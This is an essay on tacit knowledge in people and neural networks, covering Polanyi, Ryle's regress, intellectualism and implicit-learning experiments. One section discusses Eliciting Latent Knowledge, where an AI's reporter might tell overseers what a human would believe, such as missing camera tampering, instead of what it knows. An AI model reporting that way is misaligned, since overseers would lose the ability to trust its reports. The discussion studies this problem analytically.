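# Tacit and distributed knowledge that competent systems cannot readily report

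## What does it mean to know something and be unable to report it?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides what a person or machine does but that they cannot state when asked. Cyclists, doctors and native speakers have a great deal of it. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about it since the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers have more recently found what seems to be tacit knowledge inside neural networks.

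Grammar is a standard human example. Most native English speakers hear at once that "She suggested him to leave" is wrong and that "She told him to leave" is fine. Few can state the rule about which verbs allow a person followed by an infinitive. When asked for a reason, speakers usually reply that the first sentence sounds wrong, which only repeats the judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* notes that speakers can rarely, if ever, say what they know about their language.

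Line breaking provides a machine example. Emails, court rulings and computer code often keep to a fixed line width, so a language model (a program that continues text) has to put line breaks in the right places to continue such documents well. A person writing a card can see the edge coming, but the model's only input is a list of whole numbers standing for pieces of text. It must somehow count the characters on the current line, subtract the count from the width of the earlier lines, and compare what is left with the length of the next word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traced this calculation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which breaks its lines correctly but never mentions a count.

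### Polanyi's thesis, and three terms

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He had already set out the idea in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), published in a physics journal, using the example of a cyclist. She may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride without trouble. Yet it would be odd to say that she knows how to cycle but not how to coordinate the muscular acts that make up cycling. She therefore knows how to perform those acts, even though she cannot say what they are.

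Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. We can attend to it, which he called focal knowing, or rely on it while attending to something else, which he called subsidiary knowing. A batsman relies on the bat while attending to the ball, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. Similarly, the word "table" loses its meaning when we repeat it twenty times and listen to the sound. Polanyi thought we can report what we attend to, but are unsure or ignorant of what we rely on. Since every act of understanding relies on something in this way, he concluded that all knowledge has a tacit part.

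Polanyi's evidence is stronger for the modest claim that people cannot report some of what they know than for the sweeping claim that some of it cannot be described at all. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and he replied, fairly, that the cyclist knew how to perform those acts before the study and could not have told anyone about them. He also held that motion studies are always incomplete, because a learner must discover the knack of putting the acts together, and that a teacher's words always leave a gap that the pupil has to bridge by intelligent effort. This may well be true of teaching, but it does not show that part of the skill is indescribable, since a complete description can still be useless to somebody trying to stay upright on a bicycle.

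Explicit knowledge is knowledge that its holder can state. Tacit knowledge shows in what its holder does, but the holder cannot state it. Writers on the subject often use "implicit" as a synonym for "tacit", but it is best kept for a way of acquiring knowledge. Implicit learning means picking up a regularity from examples without intending to and without being able to state it, as children do with grammar. A skill can also start out explicit and become tacit, as when a driver who once recited the steps of changing gear can no longer state them.

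Tacit knowledge can be conscious. Polanyi's example is a skier racing down a slope who is intensely aware of every part of his body but cannot name the principles that keep him upright. Tacit knowledge also differs from a secret, which a person could tell but chooses not to. Honesty or pressure can bring out a secret, but neither helps a person who cannot put what they know into words.

### The answer, the method and the grounds

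A report is a statement that a system makes about its answer (what it believes), its method (how it worked out the answer or performed a task) or its grounds (what the belief rests on). A system that can report one of these may not be able to report the others.

Suppose you see an old colleague across a railway station and say "That's Anna." You have reported the answer, sincerely and probably correctly. The grounds are whatever features of her face, build and walk set her apart from everyone else on the platform, and the method is the process by which your visual system combined them. You can report very little of either. As Polanyi pointed out, any description you gave of Anna would fit millions of people, even though you could tell her apart from them at a glance. The British police of his day tried to address this problem with a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features,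 from which a witness picked the nearest matches, but the resulting picture still served only as one clue among others. Polanyi also recalls that the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only on seeing a film of him walking about. Fuchs could identify him from something in his movement without needing to be able to say what it was.

People who cannot report how they know something do not always admit it when asked. They may give a reason that they believe but that had nothing to do with how they reached their answer, which psychologists call confabulation. An honest speaker can therefore give a true answer along with a false account of where it came from.

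How much this matters depends on the listener. Someone who already trusts the speaker may need only the answer. Someone who wants to check the answer needs the grounds for it, and someone deciding whether to rely on the speaker in unfamiliar conditions would also want to know the method.

### Four grades of reportability

"Cannot report" covers several different situations, and much confusion comes from running them together. Four grades are worth keeping apart.

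1. *Ready now.* The system already holds the content in a form fit for words, and a question merely releases it. An American who knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois is in this position. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the mental activity that people can describe and control with the circuits that adjust their posture and breathing as they read.
2. *Available when asked.* The content is not in sayable form while the system is using it, and the question brings it into that form. Few people know the number of windows in their home as a number, but most can work it out by walking round in their heads. The character count belongs here: in experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a Claude model that wrapped lines without any sign of a number among its readily sayable contents answered "46" when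 asked.
3. *Available only after training or with an outside reader.* Questions alone get nothing, or get the wrong thing. Polanyi describes experiments in which people came to anticipate an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, yet named the wrong syllables when questioned; once someone had identified the right cues, people could readily observe them in themselves. In another experiment people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could register it only by amplifying its electrical trace a million times.
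4. *Not available in any form a person could check.* The content steers behaviour, but no description of it exists that a person could follow and test. It is hard to show that anything belongs in this grade, because a failed attempt to extract something shows only that the attempt failed.

A grade applies to a particular piece of knowledge, so one system can have knowledge at several grades at once. In the Anna example, the answer can be reported now, but uncovering most of the grounds for it would require a laboratory. Grades can also change. A speaker who takes a linguistics course moves some of her grammar from the third grade to the first, though perhaps not much of it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that speakers shown an accurate grammatical rule often recognise it "from the inside" as something they knew all along. Another philosopher, Stephen Stich, doubted that ordinary speakers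 would recognise most of the rules linguists propose, because the rules are too abstract and technical.

### What a neural network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Before the calculation starts, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

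The calculation then passes through a stack of layers. Each token's position has a long list of numbers, and every layer takes these lists as input, multiplies them by its own weights and adds the results back in. Part of each layer, called attention, lets one position use information from earlier positions, so the model can keep track of where a line began. The list starts with little more than the token's identity, and after the last layer it is used to score every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token. The software picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The temporary numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they differ with every text.

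Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random. The model scores the possible next tokens in a stretch of real text, and a procedure called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have given the true next token a higher score. These two steps are repeated an enormous number of times. Further training on conversations and tasks turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

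A network can hold knowledge in two places, its weights and its activations. It learns how to break lines through training, not from a rule written into the program, and that ability persists in the weights. The count for a particular line (say, 42 characters out of 50) exists only in the activations for that line.

A model generates a report the same way it generates any other text, one likely token after another. When it explains how it reached an answer, its words may draw on the activations that produced the answer or on what people tend to write when asked for an explanation, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone.

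### The claim that an honest report is nearly free

There is an attractive argument that none of this should matter much for what we most want a capable system to tell us, which is what is going on in the world. To choose well among actions, an agent has to predict their effects. If its predictions hold up across many situations, something inside it must differ whenever the relevant facts differ. Those internal differences exist before anyone asks a question, so an honest report only requires reading them out, which should take very little work compared with building the agent.

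Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrate the argument with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its core is a predictor that takes in a camera feed and a proposed series of actions and works out what the camera will show next. A search then picks the actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. But a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, also produces a good picture. If the predictor predicts exactly what a tampered camera will show, it seems it must in some sense know about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues propose attaching a second output, a reporter, to the same internal computation and asking it whether the diamond is still there. Because the predictor already has to understand the situation, the most natural way to answer may be to "directly translate its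 understanding into human language".

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also gives two reasons why translation might be simpler and take less computation than its main rival, a reporter that works out what a human viewer would believe and repeats that. First, the translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's model, whereas the rival needs an entire model of human reasoning. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator can tell whether the diamond is "in the vault" or "out of the country" by looking up its location. Second, the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, but the rival has to make its own.

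Christiano and colleagues call the argument plausible at first sight but don't endorse it, and they spend much of their report looking for ways it could fail. A reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge and one that imitates a person give identical answers wherever the human trainers can see what happened, so training on those cases cannot tell them apart. Their answers differ only in cases the trainers can't see, where an honest answer is worth having. Translation can also take more computation than imitating a person. If the predictor's model has ten trillion parts, answering even a simple question may mean consulting a great many of them. These are worst cases, chosen to show what could happen, whether or not it is likely. They show that honest reporting isn't guaranteed to take little computation, but not that it will take a lot.

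The first step of the argument deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It holds in the vault case because the designers built the planner around a predictor. An agent that learned to act well by trial and error might have no predictor, and then someone would have to show that it contains a general model of the world that could be read.

Tacit knowledge would count against the claim only if it were present in the system and affected what the system does. The equations of physics describe a cyclist rounding a corner, but that doesn't mean she knows them. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined Danish schoolboys who learn English from two different grammars and end up talking alike. Both sets of rules fit the speech of all the boys, but each set guides only half of them. In a network, researchers can test whether something guides behavior by changing it. Gurnee and colleagues did this when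 they overwrote a model's internal count and changed where it broke lines.

A counterexample to the claim would also have to be something the system still can't report when asked. The character count doesn't qualify, because a plain question elicits it. Content qualifies only if it can be reached solely through training or an outside reader, and if reaching it takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues' standard is reasonable here: training the system with a reporter should take only a little more computation than training the same system without one.

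Stated carefully, the claim that a competent system can report what it knows covers its answers but not its methods. A cyclist who cannot explain how she balances can still say where she is going, so much of what Polanyi described is compatible with the claim. Tacit grounds for an answer are a harder case, because a listener who needs them to check the answer may get an honest report and still not know whether to act on it.

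Knowledge that can be used for only one task would probably be the hardest kind to report. A person who believes that the soup contains cyanide can refuse it, warn her friends or serve it to her enemies, and the philosopher Gareth Evans took this range of uses as the mark of a belief. Knowledge of grammar seems different. Martin Davies held that tacit knowledge is cut off from inference with the rest of what we know, closed to consciousness, and framed in concepts that we possess only tacitly. An agent whose picture of the world was split into pieces like that, each tied to its own task, might plan very well, but a reporter would have no single place to read the answer from.

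## Is knowing how to do something a kind of knowing facts?

A report consists of statements, so whether anyone can report a skill seems to depend on whether the skill consists of knowing facts. If knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing facts about riding, the rider has something to report, even if she reports it badly. Otherwise, she may honestly have nothing to report. Philosophers call knowing how to do something know-how and knowing facts know-that. Intellectualists hold that know-how is a kind of know-that, and anti-intellectualists deny it.

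### Ryle's regress

The modern dispute goes back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he tried to refute what he took to be the prevailing view, that a practical act is intelligent only because an inner act of considering propositions accompanies and guides it. (A proposition is anything true or false, such as "eggs set when heated".) On that view, a clever cook consults a maxim in her head and merely carries it out. Ryle repeated the attack in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the book through which most philosophers know it.

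Ryle pointed out that consulting a maxim is also something people do well or badly. If doing it well required consulting another maxim first, and so on, nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. He compared this to a world in which no one can get a loan because no one has any money. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives a plainer example. Someone following an instruction manual needs to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If that skill also came from instructions, they would need more instructions for applying those.

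Ryle describes a clever chess player who tells his stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but still plays stupidly, because he does not think of the right tip at the right moment or cannot see how to use it. Telling him when each tip applies would not help, since he would have to apply that advice too. Lewis Carroll had described a similar problem in logic. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this and adds it to his list of premises, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Ryle thought the pupil lacked the ability to infer one truth from others, and that learning another truth could not give him that ability.

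Ryle concluded that intelligence lies in how someone acts, much as grace lies in how someone dances and adds no steps to the dance. Rules come after skill, as in cooking, which people could do before anyone wrote a cookery book. Ryle thought the book was useful chiefly to people still learning.

### The premise his critics deny

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of the regress with three assumptions:

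- Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- Knowing how to do something is knowing some fact.
- To use one's knowledge of a fact, one must contemplate the fact, that is, bring it to mind.

Suppose Hannah uses her knowledge of how to ride a bicycle whenever she rides one. Suppose also that this is knowledge of a fact, and that she must contemplate the fact to use it. Contemplating is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate that fact. This requires her to contemplate a second fact, and so on without end, so she could never ride. People do ride bicycles, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Ryle rejected the assumption that know-how is knowledge of facts.

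His critics mostly blame the assumption about contemplation. Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that he could leave a room by turning the knob and pushing the door, and so act on his knowledge that the door opens that way, without formulating that thought. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson took up Ginet's point in 2001. They also limited the assumption about action to intentional actions, because a clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how and a clumsy person who trips does not. A driver who brakes at a red light need not contemplate the light intentionally. If contemplation can be unintentional, it requires no know-how, and the regress stops after one step.

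Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that Ginet had shown only that we are not aware of contemplating facts whenever we use them. We might contemplate them unconsciously, and that would still be an act. This is possible, but the possibility alone gives us no reason to believe that we contemplate a fact every time we open a door, and the regress argument is unsupported without such a reason.

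Later writers have tried to revive Ryle's regress argument without assuming that people must contemplate a fact to use it. They assume instead that anyone who uses a fact must know how to use it. In a 2011 book, Stanley replied that this would create a regress for Ryle's own view too, because if using a fact takes further know-how, then presumably so does using know-how.

The argument refutes the view that a cook must consult a maxim before every clever act, but not the view that a fact stored in the cook guides her without being consulted. Some scholars think Ryle was targeting only the first view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* goes further and holds that restating the dispute in terms of mental states that represent propositions begs the question against him. Ryle's chess player is still a problem for intellectualists because the example doesn't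 depend on contemplation. They need to explain how someone could know all the facts and lack the skill.

### Knowing the fact in a practical way

Stanley and Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001) argues, partly from grammar, that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing facts. "Mary knows where her piano is" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where it is. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so it should be true if she knows a fact that answers the question of how to play it. One answer is enough, since someone who knows a single recipe knows how to make pasta. On this account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if, for some way of riding *w*, she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride.

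Other languages complicate the grammatical argument. French and Italian speakers can say that a person "knows to swim", with no question word, and Russian has a separate verb for know-how that never takes a question or a that-clause. Intellectualists reply that a correct translation has to be true in the same circumstances as the original, so the Russian sentence must describe knowledge of a fact if the English one does. This reply defends the argument without making it much stronger, because how English speakers build a sentence about a swimmer is indirect evidence about what the swimmer has learned.

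A more immediate difficulty is that you can know the relevant fact without knowing how to do the thing. Suppose you can't swim, and an instructor at a pool points to a swimmer and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." You believe her, and she is right. You now know that the swimmer's way of swimming is a way for you to swim, but you still don't know how to swim.

Stanley and Williamson handled such cases by requiring that Hannah grasp the fact "under a practical mode of presentation", where a mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. An astronomer may think of Venus as the morning star and as the evening star without realising that they are one planet. Similarly, you and the swimmer may be thinking of the same way of moving, you as "what she is doing over there" and she in whatever manner lets her do it. You both know the same fact, but only she grasps it practically.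 The requirement thus explains the difference between spectator and swimmer while keeping know-how a kind of know-that.

Opponents ask what it means to grasp a way of swimming practically. If it means thinking of that way as people who know how to swim do, the account explains know-how in terms of know-how. John Koethe made this objection in 2002, and others have found the notion obscure. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that the notion cannot solve the difficulty.

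"You could swim like that" might mean that you could do so after lessons or that you could do so as you are now. Stanley's 2011 book suggested that only someone who knows the second knows how to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample due to Glick. Mary, a good swimmer, forgets how she swims, though her body has not changed. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that she could swim like that as she is now, but she would still drown if she tried.

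Carlotta Pavese has done the most to explain what a practical way of thinking might be. In 2015 she modeled it on a computer program, which breaks a task down into the basic operations of the machine that runs it and basic ways of combining them. In the same way, a person grasps a task practically when she represents it through instructions she can already carry out. "Thicken the sauce with a roux" is such an instruction for a trained cook. A beginner would need it broken down into steps such as melting butter and stirring in flour. This makes the notion much less mysterious, but it also makes ability part of it, because on Pavese's view a person can represent a task practically only if she can perform it. Ryle might have accepted that. Robert Stalnaker, who is sympathetic to intellectualism, suggested in 2012 that its best version is an anti-intellectualist view of knowledge and belief in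 general.

### Ability without know-how, and skill without memory

Katherine Hawley's 2003 example counts against the simpler anti-intellectualist view that know-how is just ability. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe does not mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she absent-mindedly taps the packet, and the tapping annoys him. She succeeds every time, yet she does not know how to annoy him. Almost everyone in the debate accepts this verdict, and many add that know-how is the ability to do something intentionally. Intellectualists then argue that intentional action itself requires knowledge of facts. Someone who cuts the right wire by luck does not seem to have intentionally defused the bomb, because she did not know that cutting that wire was the way to do it.

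Stanley and Williamson also offered cases of know-how without ability. They said that a master pianist who loses her arms in an accident still knows how to play, and that a ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt she cannot do. Noë replied that a pianist also cannot play when there is no piano in the room, and nobody concludes that she has lost her skill. Losing her arms is similar, at least at first. As the years pass, it becomes less natural to say that she still knows how to play, and her brain may reorganise itself in ways that destroy the skill. If the instructor could never do the stunt, she may know how people do it without knowing how to do it herself. That seems right, and it matters for reporting because a person could write an excellent manual using the instructor's kind of knowledge.

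Brain injuries provide another kind of evidence. After surgeons removed parts of his brain, including the hippocampus, to relieve severe epilepsy, the patient H.M. could form no new memories of facts or events. Over ten trials, he nevertheless got better at tracing a five-pointed star while seeing it only in a mirror. Anti-intellectualists argue that he improved without learning facts about the task, so the skill must be something other than knowledge of facts. Pavese, and Stanley with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, replied in 2013 that H.M. still needed a fact at the start of every trial, because he could not begin until somebody told him what the task was.

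The reply shows that H.M. relied partly on facts, but not that the part that improved was a fact. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept that know-how involves more than the knowledge people can state. Pavese responded in 2019 by counting the movement plans that motor scientists study as practical representations too, even though they involve no concepts. Intellectualism can survive in that form, but the facts it refers to are then very different from anything a patient could state.

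A mixed view may be nearer the truth. Williams (2008), in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, concludes that know-how sometimes consists in knowledge of facts and sometimes does not. Someone who learns to do something by reading a manual and remembering what it says seems to have learned facts, but knowing how to swim need not be the same.

### Is knowing a fact itself a skill?

Some philosophers say the reverse, that knowing a fact is a kind of know-how. Ryle held a weaker view, that effective possession of a fact includes knowing how to use it. Suppose someone can recite a table of distances that includes the one from Oxford to Henley. Told how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley, he cannot work out how far it is from Oxford. Ryle would say that he no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. Noë added a regress argument. To grasp a proposition, you must understand the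 concepts in it. Understanding a concept may sometimes mean knowing further propositions, but this cannot go on indefinitely, so some concepts must rest on an ability. The concept of red, for example, probably rests on a readiness to apply it to red things.

Stephen Hetherington argues that knowing a fact is itself a kind of knowing how, a view he calls practicalism. On his account, to know that you are in France is to be able to represent that fact accurately in various ways, such as asserting it or answering questions about it. In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington connect this view to neuroscience. Brains build internal models of the body and its surroundings and use them to guide action. An animal knows a fact implicitly when its model is properly grounded in that fact and can guide what the animal does about it. Creatures with language can also translate between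 the model and sentences.

Piccinini and Hetherington call a representation explicit if the agent can put it into language with relatively little computation, and implicit if doing so takes a relatively large amount or is impossible. On these definitions, the claim that an honest report takes nearly no computation implies that most of what matters in a competent system is explicit. They do not measure how much computation reports take, but they give a reason to doubt that translation into language is always straightforward. A typical neural representation tracks something at a certain place and simulates how it will probably change. Unlike a sentence, it does not enter into logical operations such as negation, so "the animal represents that such-and-such is the case" is at best an approximation.

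Practicalism is probably too strong if it means that knowing the capital of Illinois differs only in degree from knowing how to swim. A person can teach someone the capital in a single sentence but can't teach them to swim that way. Both kinds of knowledge may still depend on abilities, as Ryle thought.

### Three reasons why knowledge goes unsaid

None of these theories explains why a particular piece of knowledge has stayed tacit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it goes unstated.

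*Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid for social reasons. People keep secrets, assume the listener already knows, fail to notice that a detail matters, or find that spelling everything out would take too long. In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from published papers alone. The successful builders had been in touch with people who already had a working one. Much of what they learned from these contacts could have been written down, but nobody had thought to publish it.

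*Somatic* tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, or useless once stated, because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Polanyi gave a formula that relates a cyclist's steering to her lean and speed, but no rider can apply it before she falls. Collins remarked that we could ride by following the formula if our brains worked vastly faster, or if gravity were so weak that we fell very slowly.

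*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by taking part. Balancing a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding one through traffic also requires understanding what other road users expect, which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins thought collective knowledge was the strongest kind of tacit knowledge, because a reader would need social competence to judge when any written rule applied.

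Collins's kinds correspond roughly to the grades of reportability. People can often state relational knowledge once someone asks the right question, although it may take an outsider to find a detail that no one has noticed. Describing somatic knowledge typically takes an outside observer with instruments. Collective knowledge is the most likely of the three to have no complete written form, though this is hard to establish.

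### What a skilled person could report

If intellectualists are right, a skilled person knows facts, but she may be able to express them only by pointing or showing. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who acts out a few moves and says, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer knows that this sentence is true, but nearly all of its content depends on what "this" refers to, so somebody who reads it in a transcript learns almost nothing. Even a spectator may learn less than the boxer knows, because one demonstration usually shows only part of a way of fighting. Intellectualists add that practical concepts need not be verbalisable, and that knowing how to do something differs from knowing how to explain it. Both points help their theory, but they also mean that a person may know a fact, in their sense, without being able to report it.

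When ball players catch a ball, their eyes jump ahead of it at least once during its flight, but they believe they watch it the whole way. An intellectualist can say that a player also has the correct belief about her method, because she acts as if she had it. In that case she has two conflicting beliefs, and if you ask her how she catches the ball, she will sincerely give you the false one.

If anti-intellectualists are right, there may be no sentence that reports what a skilled person knows, because her knowledge is not knowledge of a truth. Ryle wrote that experts in disciplines such as mathematics and tactics "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it by performing well. But in the same address he held that it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. These claims are compatible because such an explanation describes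 the skill from outside. Giving one takes further abilities, which he listed as abstracting, expressing and impressing, and a good performer may lack all of them.

Neither theory therefore settles how much of a given skill anyone can write down. A follower of Ryle can admit that a cookery book records a great deal about how to cook, and an intellectualist can admit that reading the facts a swimmer knows would not enable someone to swim. To find out, one has to ask people who have each skill what they know and compare their answers with what they do.

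## Can people learn rules and skills they cannot state?

Nobody has a complete list of what a cyclist knows, so nobody can tell how much she leaves out when she explains cycling. Since the 1960s, psychologists have avoided this problem by inventing small tasks and teaching people to do them. Because the experimenters wrote the rules of these tasks, they can check how well people follow the rules and how fully people can state them.

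### Letter strings from a hidden grammar

The American psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967, in a paper on artificial grammars. Each grammar was a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on every arrow. To make a string, you follow the arrows from the start to the exit and write down the letters you pass. The grammar below works the same way but is smaller than Reber's.

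| Where you are | Letters you may write, and where each takes you |
|---|---|
| Point 1 (start) | T, to point 2; V, to point 3 |
| Point 2 | P, back to point 2; T, to point 3 |
| Point 3 | X, back to point 3; V, to the exit |

The shortest route through point 2 gives TTV, and going round the loops gives longer strings such as TPPTXV. TPXV is illegal because only P or T can follow a P. TXV is also illegal, because X cannot come straight after an opening T. This is harder to spot because the pairs TX and XV both occur in legal strings such as TTXV.

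In a typical experiment, people first memorise about twenty strings that follow the rules of a grammar. The experimenter does not mention the grammar, as Perruchet (2008) notes in *Implicit learning*, and discourages people from analysing the strings. After the memorising, the experimenter tells people that the strings followed rules. People then see new strings, about half of which follow the rules, and have to pick out the ones that do.

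In 1967, Reber's participants judged 79% of the strings correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Scores in later experiments have more often been between 60% and 70%. Participants can say at once whether they think a string is legal, but they can say little that would explain their scores. They may mention a common opening or a letter that tends to repeat, but they say that other strings simply looked wrong, and they do not come close to describing the diagram. Reber concluded that his participants had learned the abstract rules of the grammar without being aware of it.

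In 1989, Robert Mathews and colleagues tested how much useful knowledge people's descriptions contained. They had participants stop at intervals and tell an unseen partner how to choose. Other people then judged strings using only these instructions. They beat chance but did worse than the people who had given the instructions. The instructions evidently left out some of what the instructors knew, but part of the shortfall may have come from people failing to apply good advice, as Ryle's chess player does.

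### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied tasks that look more like a job. In one of them, people managed a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they chose how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and the computer showed how much sugar the factory had produced. They had to reach a target output and stay there. Nobody told them the rule:

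output now = 2 × workers − previous output

Here the number of workers is in hundreds and output is in thousands of tons, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the computer also raised or lowered the result by 1,000 tons.

The rule is awkward because the same decision has different effects at different times. Suppose the target is 9,000 tons, the factory has just made 5,000, and you employ 700 workers. Leaving aside the random shifts, output will be 2 × 7 − 5 = 9 thousand tons, which meets the target. If you then keep 700 workers because that number worked, output falls back to 2 × 7 − 9 = 5 thousand tons.

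Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about it afterwards. Verbal instruction helped them answer more questions correctly but did not improve their control of the factory unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. People who controlled the factory better also tended to answer the questions worse. Broadbent and his colleagues took these results to suggest that people learn in two ways, one selective and reportable and the other by passively picking up which things go together.

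### What a fair test has to ask

In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) reviewed this research and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established unconscious learning. They judged tests of awareness by two criteria. Under the *information criterion*, a test must measure the knowledge people used to do the task. Under the *sensitivity criterion*, it must detect conscious knowledge as well as the performance measure detects learning.

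The information criterion casts doubt on Reber's conclusion. Suppose you studied some strings from the grammar above and remember only that TP, PT, TX and XV were common pairs. You can reject TPXV because you have never seen PX, and you will score above chance on the whole test. You won't be able to describe the diagram because you never learned it.

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) tested this explanation in *Synthetic grammar learning*. Some participants studied only a list of the letter pairs that the strings contained, yet they judged new strings no differently from people who had studied whole strings. In a further experiment, people found it easier to reject strings with an unfamiliar pair, like TPXV, than strings with familiar pairs in the wrong places, like TXV. Finally, the researchers asked people which pairs they recognised, and this knowledge appeared sufficient to account for their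 scores on the standard test. People seem to have learned fragments that they could identify when asked.

The sugar-factory questionnaire has a similar weakness. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, pointed out that twelve possible outputs and twelve possible workforces make 144 situations. People who find the target quickly and stay near it see few of these, while people who keep missing it see many. The questions covered situations from across the range, so poor controllers were more likely to have seen the ones they were asked about.

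Buchner and colleagues had 38 students run the factory for two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who met more different situations tended to hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but answer more questions correctly (0.37). This might also explain why practice didn't improve people's answers in the original experiments, since they would have spent much of it on situations they had already met.

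A second experiment gave this explanation mixed support. Some people got a new target in every block, so they met more situations than people with a constant target (39.5 on average, against 31.1). Buchner and colleagues expected the group with changing targets to answer more questions correctly, but they answered fewer correctly (8.2 of 24, against 9.7). The number of situations people have met therefore only partly explains how well they answer. Still, a good controller might do badly on questions about situations she has avoided, even if there are no two learning systems interfering with each other.

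The sensitivity criterion applies to how experimenters ask. To answer "How did you decide?", people must recall what they know without help, and they may not mention a hunch they only half trust. The grammar test is much easier, because people see a string and answer yes or no. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) used both kinds of question in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*. The rules people volunteered did not fully account for how well they classified strings, but their judgements about isolated parts of strings did. In terms of the four grades of reportability, much of this knowledge is available when asked, if the question is specific enough.

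An experiment in which the same change affected conscious and unconscious learning in opposite ways would be better evidence that they are separate systems than people's failure to answer questions about what they learned. Shanks and St. John knew of only one study that had come close. In 1988 Hayes and Broadbent asked people to make a simulated person friendly by choosing how friendly or unfriendly to be themselves. In one version the simulated person reacted to the participant's latest choice, and people could explain the rule well. In the other it reacted to their choice on the previous turn, and people explained the rule poorly. Hayes and Broadbent then changed the rule. The change disrupted people more in the delayed version when they had nothing else to do, but more in the immediate version when they also had to produce random letters or digits. This fitted the idea that the extra task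 occupied a conscious system and left an unconscious one free to work. Green and Shanks repeated the experiments in 1993 and did not find this reversal.

Twenty years later, Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, applied similar standards to research on decisions. They asked that tests of awareness also be immediate, so that people have no time to forget, and reliable, meaning unaffected by irrelevant pressures such as a wish to please the experimenter. They found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas they reviewed. Part of their case concerned people's explanations of their own choices.

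### The trouble with finding no awareness

The usual evidence for unconscious learning is that a group does well on a task but no better than chance on a test of awareness. Statisticians also object that a small group can easily look unaware when its members are slightly aware, because random variation in scores can hide a weak effect.

Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and David Shanks examined this problem in 2016 using experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a letter T, among similar shapes. Some layouts repeat, and people get faster at finding the target in them. When asked afterwards which layouts they had seen before, they often seem unable to tell. The researchers collected 73 studies with 181 analyses of such awareness tests. They pooled the analyses that gave enough detail and found that people did better than chance by about 0.31 standard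 deviations. With 20 participants, an ordinary significance test would miss an effect of this size about three times out of four.

Vadillo and colleagues concluded that the learning was conscious, but their data don't support a conclusion that strong. Participants were slightly aware on average, which doesn't show that awareness caused the learning or that everyone who learned was aware. It does show that many studies reported "no awareness" because they had too few participants to detect it.

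If researchers keep only the participants who scored at chance on an awareness test, the "unaware" group will still include some people who were aware but scored poorly by bad luck. Shanks made this criticism in 2017, and it applies whenever someone uses an unreliable test to sort people into those who know and those who don't.

### What the defenders reply

A test of awareness can also be too sensitive. One that detects everything people consciously know will probably also detect some things they know unconsciously. If you choose TX over PX because TX feels familiar, you pass the test, but you may not know where the feeling came from or that it is helping you judge strings. Shanks and St. John themselves list this kind of contamination among the problems of measuring awareness.

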